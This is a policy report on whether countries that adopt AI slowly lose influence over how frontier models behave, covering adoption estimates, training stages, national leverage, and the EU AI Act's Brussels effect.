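# Does cautious national adoption of AI cede influence over how frontier systems behave?

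## What counts as cautious adoption, and where a model's behaviour is decided

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the AI systems that people around the world use to write, program, search and ask for advice. Those companies decide what the systems refuse to do and how they handle contested political questions. Most other countries choose only whether to use the systems, how quickly to adopt them, and on what conditions.

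Some countries have chosen to adopt AI slowly, and there are different views on whether this reduces their influence over how frontier systems behave. One view is that it does, because a country with few users gives developers little feedback and little money, so others settle the norms. An opposing view is that a cautious country with a large market can set terms by law. A third is that users have little influence in any country, because the developer and the government it answers to control how the model behaves.

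A frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time, together with the product through which people use it. The developer is the company that trains the model. Adoption means actual use by a country's people, firms and government, as distinct from the country's laws on AI. Cautious adoption is use that a country deliberately keeps slower, narrower or more conditional to reduce harm.

### Four things that go by the name of caution

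People debating cautious adoption often conflate low use, strict regulation, delayed release of particular products, and outright bans. These can occur together or separately, and they have different effects on a developer.

Low use is the simplest form of cautious adoption to identify, but most low use is not due to caution. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts AI use at 15.4% in the poorer countries it groups as the Global South, where 88.9% of people have electricity, 65.7% have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills. A country held back by its power grid may well lose whatever influence comes with use, but it did not give up that influence for safety.

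Strict regulation puts duties on the companies that build AI or on the organisations that use it. The EU AI Act, for example, most heavily regulates model developers and uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and barely regulates people who use a chatbot at home. A country can therefore have strict AI laws and still use AI heavily in everyday life.

In a delayed release, a product reaches one country months after others. The developer usually chooses the delay, often because it is unsure how local privacy or competition law applies. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the US and UK in March 2023, but to users in the EU only in July. People in the EU could use rival chatbots in the meantime, so a company may lose some users through such a delay while the country's total use hardly changes.

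Bans range from a rule about government phones to a block on a service for the whole population. A country can also ban one supplier while adopting AI rapidly overall. South Korea suspended new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek for some weeks in early 2025, and over the following year its AI use grew faster than any other country's, according to Microsoft's estimates.

### Where a model gets its behaviour

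Developers shape a model's behaviour in stages, and outsiders can influence each stage differently. India and Pakistan both claim the region of Kashmir, so the question of who it belongs to is a useful example to follow through the stages.

In the first stage, the developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing from the web, books, computer code and licensed collections. The model picks up languages, facts and many common attitudes from this text. If most of the text about Kashmir calls it disputed, the model starts with that phrasing. Outsiders influence this stage mainly through what they have already written. A country whose language fills much of the web is well represented in the training text even if nobody there uses a chatbot. Publishers can license or withhold their archives, governments can open national libraries, and copyright and privacy law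 limits what a developer may collect. The developer still chooses what to keep and how much weight to give it.

A model at this point continues text competently but does not answer questions consistently. Post-training teaches it to do so, and also produces most of its refusals and stated values. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. People, and increasingly other models, then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the records of these choices are called preference data. In the classic method, a second model learns from this data to predict which answer a person would pick, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well with that predictor. If raters prefer an even-handed account of Kashmir, the model will learn to give one. Paid raters make some of these comparisons, following guidelines that the developer writes. Users can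 also contribute, because the developer may add their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the data. Everyday use in a country could influence the model most directly at this stage, although a developer that pools comparisons from everywhere dilutes any one country's share.

Raters and grading models judge answers against a behaviour specification, the developer's written account of how its models should act. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. On Kashmir, a specification might tell the model to set out the main positions and endorse none. The developer trains the model to follow the document and tests whether it does. Outsiders have no vote on the text, though they can respond to a consultation, lobby, publish embarrassing test results, or pass a law that the company then has to write into its rules.

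After training, whoever builds a product on the model can give it instructions, usually in text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. The builder may be the developer, or a bank, school system or ministry that pays for access. The instructions can set a tone, rule out topics or require one country's official terminology, and the builder can rewrite them in an afternoon. For example, the builder of an Indian education product could tell the model to follow the Indian government's maps. A government with a procurement budget has real influence over these instructions, within limits that the developer sets.

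The last stage is a country-specific filter. Separate software checks the user's location, then blocks a question, removes an answer or substitutes a fixed reply, without changing the model. This is the easiest stage for governments to influence, because a legal order can specify the content and the territory, and the company can comply without retraining the model.

How widely a change applies depends on the stage at which it is made. Training text, post-training and the specification all shape the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A developer normally serves the same weights to every country, so changing them affects users everywhere. Product instructions and country filters normally affect only users in one place or of one product. However, a developer can train a separate national version, or apply one country's rule to everybody because running a single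 version is cheaper. Usually, though, a government that gets a developer to filter content about Kashmir for its own residents changes nothing for a user in Brazil, so the filter is not influence over how frontier systems behave in general.

### Five channels of national influence

A country can reach these stages through five channels. Feedback has the most obvious link to adoption, and includes ratings, corrections, complaints and any conversations that the developer uses for training. Revenue is what the country's users, firms and public bodies pay, which gives the developer a reason to care whether they are satisfied. Law covers orders, fines, conditions of sale and exclusion from the market. Standards are technical rules that companies, experts and national bodies agree on in committees, and buyers or regulators may later require them. Ownership or jurisdiction belongs to the country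 where the developer has its headquarters, staff and computers, whose government can inspect the developer, restrict its exports or take a stake in it.

Slow adoption weakens some of these more than others. It directly reduces feedback and revenue, but has little effect on jurisdiction and probably not much on standards, where a country needs engineers and patience more than it needs chatbot users. The effect on law is harder to judge. Leverage, the ability to make a developer change its conduct through a credible offer or threat, depends partly on what the developer would lose by leaving the market, and a country with few paying users has less to threaten with. But potential customers count too, and a developer may still make concessions for access to a large market that has barely begun to buy. Whether caution cedes influence therefore depends on how much feedback and revenue matter to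 a model's behaviour, and how far the force of law relies on present use.

### How much countries use AI

The broadest cross-country figures on AI use come from Microsoft. It estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st at 31.3%.

A second-quarter edition followed in September 2026, and press reports carry many of its figures. Most of the figures in the last column below come from *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper البيان. Japan's comes from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口 AI 采用率 2026Q2 达 18.8%，环比增长 1%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, which also lists the United States as still in 21st place.

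| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Spain | 39.7% | 44.2% | – |
| Netherlands | 36.3% | 42.1% | – |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
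| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | – |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | – |

The reports differ on one number, the Emirates' second-quarter figure. IT之家 gives 70.1%, which is the first-quarter figure and looks like a carry-over. البيان gives 73.3%, and so does *Yapay zekâ kullanımı yüzde 18,8'e çıktı* (Küstür, 2026), a Turkish report on the same edition.

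These are modelled estimates, and the model has several joints that could slip. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, multiply three quantities:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first quantity comes from logs of visits to AI sites, mostly from Windows computers. The second combines counts of active Windows devices with outside data on Windows' market share. The third assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic generally, which Misra and colleagues concede is difficult to validate. They also subtract people who use AI on both kinds of device, treating phone use and computer use as independent, which they think slightly overstates the total.

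The estimates for Europe need correcting because in parts of it the vast majority of Windows users decline to share their data. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Misra and colleagues mix its observed rate of AI use with the global rate. The country's own rate gets a weight of *a*/*A*, where *a* is its opt-in rate and *A* is the world average opt-in rate, and the global rate gets the rest. If a country opts in at half the average rate, the two rates count equally, before the adjustments for devices and phones. This lowers the estimate for a country that uses AI more than the world average. If France is one of the countries affected, its true lead over the United States may be larger than the table shows, provided the people who share data are typical.

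Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) counts anyone who visits one of 19 tracked tools even once as a user, the same as someone who uses them daily. The estimate therefore measures reach, while feedback and revenue depend on how much people use the tools and what they pay. It also does not separately measure adoption by firms or governments. The figure for China is especially doubtful because Microsoft's data on the country are partly limited and the 19 tools do not include ByteDance's popular assistant Doubao.

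A country with a low rate of use can also have more users than one with a high rate. India has a little under a billion people of working age, so 17.6% comes to roughly 170 million users, while Ireland's 48.4% comes to fewer than 2 million. If influence depends on the volume of feedback, India may have far more influence than Ireland.

### What the figures do to the premise

Estimates of everyday use do not support the usual picture of a lightly regulated America ahead of a heavily regulated Europe. Eight of the 22 EU members in the first-quarter table were above the United States, with Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands each more than ten percentage points ahead. Fourteen were below, though Denmark, Germany and Poland were within 0.3 points, a gap far too small for this method to resolve. The AI Act covers all 22 countries, so it cannot explain why their figures range from 17.5%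 in Romania to 48.4% in Ireland.

Income is a better candidate for explaining how much a country uses AI. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's AI use and its GDP per head, though the United States and Denmark both use AI less than their wealth would predict. Regulation may still affect use. France might use AI even more without the Act, and hospitals, banks and ministries, which the law constrains more, could be adopting it slowly while individuals adopt it quickly. But the figures do show that a country's rate of use can't be inferred from the strictness of its law.

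They also show few clear cases of cautious adoption. Most countries with low use are poor. Japan is the conspicuous rich exception, but its 2025 AI law is light and carries no penalties, and Microsoft links the country's recent growth in use partly to better Japanese in the models. On a standard test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. Microsoft sells these products and the evidence is only a correlation, but it fits the possibility that many Japanese people stayed away because the tools were worse in their language.

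## The case that slow adopters lose influence

Low use costs a country influence only if use gives it a say in how models behave. Various think tanks, economists and companies hold parts of the argument that it does, but few of them set out the whole. Put together from their claims, it runs like this:

1. Developers learn from users how their models should behave.
2. Developers work hardest to serve the markets that pay them.
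3. Governments that use AI learn enough about it to make specific demands.
4. Norms for how models behave settle early and are hard to change later.
5. So a country that adopts AI slowly has less say over how frontier systems behave.

The argument is strongest in a hypothetical case like this one. Suppose Chile puts an AI tutor in all its schools next year, and Austria waits five years. Chilean teachers complain that the tutor writes pupils' essays for them. Their ministry pays for millions of accounts and has staff who have watched the lessons, so it asks for a tutor that gives hints first and alerts a teacher when a pupil seems distressed. The developer likes the idea, adds it to its behaviour specification and trains its next model to follow it. By the time Austria buys a tutor, rival products work the same way. If the Austrian ministry thinks that what pupils confide to the tutor should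 stay private, it has to argue against an established practice.

Premises 1 to 4 are all empirical, but the conclusion depends on some more than others. Hardly anyone doubts that companies look after paying customers, but that might get a country no more than a discount or better grammar in its own language. Expertise helps a ministry phrase a demand, but the developer can still refuse it. The conclusion depends most on the claim that developers learn from users. They would have to take values from users as well as error reports, and train what they learn into the weights that every country gets. How long the loss lasts depends on whether norms settle early. If norms stay open to change, Austria would have no say for five years but would gain one afterwards.

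The argument also concerns a country's share of the world's users, which can grow while its rate of use stays low. Japan's share has grown since early 2025, though the Japanese still use AI much less than the French.

### Use as bargaining power

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the broadest claim for wide use. In the foreword, Blair, the former British prime minister, writes that countries slow to deploy AI will see their "ability to influence events – abroad and at home – progressively diminished". Because the United States and China hold more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, the institute advises most countries to seek room for choice rather than self-sufficiency. Wide deployment is one source of that choice. A government that pools demand across its ministries or with its neighbours becomes a customer worth competing for, and the institute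 expects it to be able to "influence vendor behaviour".

Two of the paper's case studies fit this argument poorly. The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate of AI use, yet it accepted export controls and limits on collaboration with China to secure American computing power. Japan uses little AI for a rich country, but the institute calls it a "credible norm-setter", partly because it led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 governments developed shared principles for advanced AI. The paper warns that a state's attempts to steer suppliers may be merely symbolic if it lacks market power or credible institutions. It thanks staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their advice, and all three companies would profit from the deployment it recommends.

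Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, explains why revenue might matter so much. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, writes about middle powers, meaning countries with real economic weight but no frontier developer of their own. On his account, a developer will offer its full range of products in a country only if

revenue there > cost of meeting local rules + cost of localization

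where localization means adapting the product to the country's language, laws or norms. Cautious adoption can hurt on both sides, because low use cuts revenue and strict conditions raise costs. If a country's users brought in $40 million a year and its rules cost $50 million to meet, the developer would do better to leave, or to sell a reduced product, than to change its conduct. Leicht accepts that a large enough consumer market might keep developers interested. He also urges governments to negotiate soon, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI grows. That is a claim about bargaining power, and it could be true even if norms for model behaviour stayed open for decades.

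However, much of the leverage Leicht wants middle powers to have comes from holding bottlenecks rather than from using AI. These are things that stay scarce when intelligence becomes cheap, such as Japanese robotics or the Dutch machines that print circuits on advanced chips. The Netherlands would still have those machines if Dutch offices stopped using chatbots.

Adoption is more central to *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which Carnegie and the Foundation for American Innovation both published. Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers can still win the race to "favourably adapt" frontier AI into their governments and economies, by which they mean fitting a country's institutions to the technology. They accept that middle powers "do not control whether and how AI gets built". They ask how these countries can guarantee access to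 imported models, how to reform the public sector, which economic bottleneck to occupy, and how to support citizens as income moves from wages to capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI. Leicht has since argued that allied middle powers should build frontier models themselves, though according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June, he thinks it probably won't happen.

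The economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Jesús Saa-Requejo want Europe to win the "race to adopt". In Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover*, they compare Europe today with nineteenth-century America and Germany, which came to industry after Britain but were large enough to make good use of it. They would remove the AI Act's provisions on manufacturing and health care, subsidise firms that build AI into production, and review harms after the fact instead of approving systems in advance. They fear Europe will end up like its own hotels, which pay a booking platform fees of up to 30%. So they would use access to the European market to make developers provide standard interfaces and let customers take their fine-tuning data to a competitor.

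Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue against caution, but their leverage comes from law and market size, and the EU could make the same demand before its factories had adopted any AI. They discuss only who keeps the profits, though their proposal also suggests how adoption could affect the way systems behave. A customer that can switch suppliers in a week, unlike one that is locked in, can threaten to leave, and could use that threat to ask for changes in how the system behaves as well as a lower price.

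### Officials who do not use AI

Lizka Vaintrob of the research group Forethought argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that officials who fall far behind companies in using AI will be unable to oversee them. Vaintrob's first concern is that an agency without people who know AI well can't easily compare suppliers, test their claims or run a system without the suppliers' help. Meanwhile, companies use AI to speed up their own work and may take consequential steps that regulators don't understand, so the agency has to rely on what the companies tell it. It may also come to depend on systems that someone has shaped, perhaps subtly, "to advance a particular agenda". Leicht adds in *Import Imperatives* that AI-written filings and legal challenges could swamp an office that lacks comparable tools.

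Vaintrob's evidence comes from the US federal government. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Federal use has since grown quickly, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, but a handful of large agencies still dominate it. These figures show that the government lags behind companies in adopting AI, but not that the lag has weakened oversight. The US government also has legal power over the leading developers that no middle power has.

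A state can also acquire expertise without using AI widely. Vaintrob recommends higher pay for technical staff and proper funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to test models. A cautious country could take similar steps while keeping chatbots out of its courts and schools. Thirty good testers would probably learn more about how a model handles Kashmir than 30,000 civil servants using it to shorten memos. But testers mostly look for faults they have already thought of. If a model keeps misreading one clause of a housing-benefit rule, they might not notice until a benefits office uses it every day.

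Vaintrob does not recommend haste, and warns that reliance on AI can weaken a government's oversight of the companies that supply it. But waiting is also risky, because an agency that has put off adoption may rush to bring in powerful systems after a crisis or conspicuous failure, with less testing and little experience. If so, steady early use is the more careful policy.

### Learning by gradual release

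OpenAI has long argued that developers and the public should learn together. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) recommends approaching AGI (defined as AI generally smarter than humans) through a series of steadily stronger releases, because a sudden jump would leave no time to adjust. Gradual release gives the developer experience of its systems in the real world, gives governments time to write rules, and lets people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on very wide limits for AI, within which users could adjust a model's behaviour for themselves.

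OpenAI still makes this case. In New Delhi in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that society must "contend with and use" each new level of capability (Digital Watch transcript, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). He said that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, and that the country was well placed to shape AI as well as build it. He did not explain how those users would affect decisions about the model. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) likewise say that OpenAI developed its systems partly by "learning from how people used them", and they want societies as well as companies to shape the future.

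If few Japanese people use ChatGPT, OpenAI can still discover most of its faults from Indian and American users, and will mainly miss those that appear in Japanese or in Japanese settings. Japan may lose more than OpenAI does, because its people have less chance to learn how they want AI to behave. People who have never used an AI companion may not know whether they want it to express affection, or to tell a lonely user to call a friend. When the developer consults the public, such a country may have only general principles to offer. It can still learn something by watching other countries, and may avoid some harm by doing so.

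OpenAI sells the product it wants people to try, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from use suits the company's commercial strategy. But OpenAI said in its 2023 essay that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits.

### From growth to values

Most of these authors make an economic or security argument and leave any claim about model behaviour implicit. Leicht, both alone and with Ball, writes about growth, security, state capacity and the terms of access. Garicano and Saa-Requejo write about profits and competition. Vaintrob discusses how AI systems behave, but mainly as a danger to governments that rely on them.

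The Tony Blair Institute names "misalignment with national norms" as one risk of depending on foreign models. It notes that English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and Arabic less than 1%. It mostly recommends local remedies, such as fine-tuning open models on national data or building applications at home. For agreements with frontier developers, it recommends guaranteed computing capacity, stable prices, protection against interruption, emergency access and audit rights, none of which would require a developer to change its model's values.

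OpenAI believes society should have a say in how AI behaves and what values it reflects, according to The Decoder. Under a plan from Forethought, middle powers would use their leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them.

The economic claim extends to behaviour only if a developer will give way on values as it does on price. A discount for India costs the developer some Indian revenue, but training the shared model to endorse India's position on Kashmir would anger users in Pakistan and probably break the developer's own rule about contested questions. If India were a big enough customer to insist, an instruction that applied only there would cause the developer far fewer problems. Commercial weight should therefore win local changes much more easily than global ones. The exception is a request that few other customers mind,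 such as having the Chilean tutor give hints before answers, where a large early customer could well set the behaviour for everyone.

### The exporter's version

White House officials also talk about adoption and influence, but their concern is whose technology the world uses. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that he wanted American technology to "become the standard". MeriTalk reported that he would consider it a win if American technology made up, say, 80% of global compute in five years. That September, Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring it by tokens, the fragments of text that models process, though Axios noted that Chinese use would be hard to count.

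A country's speed of adoption has little effect on the American share of tokens. Suppose American models process 60 of every 100 tokens worldwide. If Germany doubles its use and splits the added use between American and Chinese models in the same proportion, the American share stays at 60%. If German use stays flat but German firms replace Chinese models with American ones, the share rises. By this measure, Washington does better if Germany adopts AI cautiously and buys American models than if it adopts AI enthusiastically and uses Chinese ones. Sacks and Krishnan justified the goal on grounds of economic and military strength, and neither mentioned the values a model expresses.

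Their two measures can also give different results. Fortune's *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* (2026) reported that Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, uses the Chinese model Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on American chips in an American data centre. That use would count as American in a share of computing power and as Chinese in a share of models. A model's trained values are in its weights, whichever chips it runs on, so Sacks could get his 80% even if people around the world took much of their advice from Chinese models.

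## The case that cautious countries can set terms through regulation

A country that uses little AI can still pass laws about it, and a developer that wants to sell there has to obey them. Austria, for example, waited five years to buy the AI tutor that Chile had helped to shape, but it belongs to the European Union, which could forbid companies to store what pupils confide to a tutor. Each company would then have to decide whether to build a more private tutor for Europe only or for everyone.

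The best-known theory of that decision comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its rules without treaties or other countries' cooperation. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply an EU rule worldwide although only the EU requires it. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rule into their own law. The EU's data-protection rules, chiefly the GDPR, had both effects. Many websites around the world began asking all their visitors for consent to cookies, and California and Brazil passed laws that drew on the GDPR.

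### Five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions for the effect:

1. The market is so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
2. The government has the expertise and powers to make its rules stick.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rules cover people or things that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers.
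5. Companies find it impractical or too expensive to run a separate version for that market.

Bradford thinks that only the EU currently meets all five conditions, so the theory offers little to a cautious country acting alone. Austria, for example, has about 9 million people and can set terms only as part of the EU's market of 450 million, and only if other member states agree.

The size of that market does seem to keep developers in it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK, according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the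 four companies. European users lose out when this happens, but the companies brought most of their models to Europe on time. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the GDPR caused most of the regulatory delays and that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

The EU also has the regulatory capacity, at least on paper, as its AI Office has had the power to inspect models and restrict them from the market since August 2026. Ordinary Europeans won't leave the EU to get access to a better chatbot. Businesses are somewhat more mobile. A manufacturer could build its next automated factory outside the EU, but few would move an existing one because of an AI rule.

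### What the EU asks of frontier developers

Whether the EU's rules are strict enough to matter depends on what they cover. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have many uses, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how their models work, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train counts as a possible "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks the tests reveal and track serious incidents. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, puts the fines at up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, but expects them only after a long exchange between company and regulator.

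A separate part of the Act requires developers to make chatbots disclose that they are AI and to mark AI-generated content. The Act also bans a few uses, including some manipulative techniques.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its three chapters provide a standard form for documenting a model, practical ways to comply with copyright law, and practices for developers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter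 scrutiny and smaller fines.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the EU's AI Code of Practice. Meta refused. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", TechInformed reported. The Commission's list of signatories includes no large Chinese developer.

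Companies that signed have not always complied. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that some companies had published only a paragraph or two about their training data when the Commission could not yet enforce the transparency duty. OpenAI has since told Axios that it is publishing training data summaries (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026).

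These are strict rules about process, and hardly any of them concern what a model says. A developer could complete all the required paperwork and still train its model to call Kashmir Indian, Pakistani or disputed. The main exception is the duty to reduce systemic risk. If tests show that a model helps people make weapons, the developer may train it to refuse, and because the same weights are used everywhere, it will then refuse outside the EU too. The EU might well make models safer worldwide this way, but it would not make them reflect European views on speech or religion.

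### When one version is cheaper than two

Even a strict European rule changes products only in Europe if companies can cheaply make a separate version for that market. Bradford distinguishes three kinds of obstacle to doing so. Some are legal, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some are technical, because the company can't isolate one market's part of the system. The rest are economic, because a separate version is possible but costs too much.

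Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most detailed treatment of what it costs a company to maintain a separate version for Europe. Their main idea is "early forking". If a rule forces a change early in development, such as different training data, the company has to maintain two systems from that point on. If the company can comply at the end of development, it can maintain one system and turn off a feature for European users. After the EU revised its driver-assistance rules in 2018, for example, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

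A company that has decided to stay in the EU will apply a rule worldwide if

cost of running two versions > extra cost of complying outside the EU

The extra cost of applying a rule abroad includes staff and lost foreign sales, minus any gains from foreign customers who like the change. In an invented example, a developer makes $400 million a year in Europe. The EU then requires models to refuse to guess a person's religion from their writing, and complying in Europe costs $100 million a year. The developer stays because it still makes $300 million. Advertisers outside Europe would pay $30 million a year for the guesses the EU forbids.

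The outcome depends on what kind of compliance the regulator accepts. If a filter on European accounts is enough and costs $2 million a year, the developer will install it and keep selling guesses elsewhere. But suppose users keep getting round the filter, and the regulator insists on a model trained to refuse. A second model for Europe would cost $80 million a year to train, test and run, so it would be cheaper for the developer to give up the $30 million and train the refusal into the one model that everybody uses.

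The same figures suggest how much influence the EU would lose by being cautious. If Europeans used half as much AI and the developer's European profit fell to $200 million, it would still pay $100 million to stay, and the rule would still spread. If profit fell to $80 million, the developer would leave and the EU would lose all influence over the model. A large market can therefore be quite cautious before it loses leverage, but a small one would lose it much sooner. Growth elsewhere could also weaken the EU's influence. If advertisers abroad came to want $90 million worth of guesses, a second model at $80 million would pay for itself, even if nothing had changed in Europe.

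The actual cost of offering a separate European version is harder to estimate. Siegmann and Anderljung note that fine-tuning a finished model may be enough to satisfy some rules, which would be much cheaper than training a new one. Companies can also identify European customers cheaply, usually by their IP address. But some companies fear criticism for giving customers elsewhere a worse product, which is a reason to offer the same version everywhere. Companies are less likely to extend rules that require human oversight to users outside Europe, because the cost of overseers grows with the number of users.

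### A worldwide watermark

Anthropic supplied the clearest case so far in August 2026. New Claude models embed a hidden pattern in the text they generate, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the marks apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". The company made the commitment under a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content.

EU law prompted this global change. Anthropic may have applied the marks worldwide because the Act can apply to a foreign system whose output people use in the EU, and a developer can't know where a paragraph written in São Paulo will end up. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, pointed out that a very similar law came into force on the same day in California, Anthropic's home state, and that law may also have contributed. The cost of maintaining two versions probably doesn't explain the decision, since Anthropic could presumably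 have left the marks off outside Europe at little expense. The mark lets software detect where a text came from, but it doesn't change Claude's opinions.

### Which rules were likely to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, before ChatGPT existed and before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply some parts abroad and not others:

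| Subject of the rule | Would companies apply it abroad? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Likely | Makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and testing a second is expensive |
| Hiring and staff management | Likely for some systems | International platforms are hard to split by country |
| General-purpose models, if the Act came to cover them | Plausible | Changes to the underlying model are expensive to duplicate |
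| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | Weak effect | A company can show them to Europeans only |
| Credit scoring and most government uses | Unlikely | Suppliers already serve national or regional markets |
| Banned uses | Unlikely | Companies can go on selling them elsewhere |

Their strongest predictions remain untested. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

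Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy the high-risk rules, especially governments that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to borrow from the Act, because China has modelled earlier laws on European ones, though it was unlikely to accept limits on its own surveillance. But a copied law may have little effect. More than a dozen countries borrowed from the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which had led to few significant court cases even in Europe.

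Alex Engler expected a more "limited" effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He thought it would depend on how far a system connects people across borders. LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms learn from one worldwide network, so a change made for Europe tends to affect everyone. A company that builds separate hiring software for each client can follow the Act only in the versions used in the EU. A frontier chatbot resembles both, because its weights are as hard to divide as LinkedIn's network but its instructions and filters are as easy to vary as the hiring software. Engler did expect websites to show AI notices to all their visitors, since few would build a separate chatbot for Europe.

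### Does the EU dictate, or learn?

The political scientist Ben Crum doubts that the EU is setting a world standard. In Crum's view, regulators everywhere face the same uncertainty about AI, try different rules and borrow what works from one another. The EU's AI Act still leaves much open, which makes it hard for other governments to copy. It has one system of control for high-risk uses, mostly run by national authorities, and another for general-purpose models, run from Brussels, and Crum thinks either could come to dominate.

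Crum also argues that companies can easily divide AI products by country, because customers can replace one model with another and many products are tailored to a particular use. This is convincing for software in a car or a hospital scanner, but less so for the underlying models, which a few companies train and sell everywhere and whose behaviour is the subject of this report.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024) warn that the EU could export its AI Act without the values behind it. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power over the single market and borrowed the methods of product-safety law. Those methods suit risks that engineers can measure, such as a faulty brake, much better than they suit discrimination or damage to democracy. Almada and Radu worry that companies may treat compliance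 as proof that they have protected people's rights, and that other countries may copy the method along with its gaps. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) also saw good reasons to doubt that the Act would become a global standard.

Countries that import the rules may not welcome them. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that EU-style digital law places heavy compliance costs on poorer economies, and that they should write flexible rules of their own. ITIF opposes much of this regulation, but it agrees with the EU's admirers that EU rules spread to other countries. If they do, a Kenyan company may have to follow terms set in Brussels, whether Kenya adopts AI quickly or slowly.

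### What company disclosures can tell us

In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published data on how 2,973 companies around the world govern their use of AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of this non-EU group, the largest share of any country.

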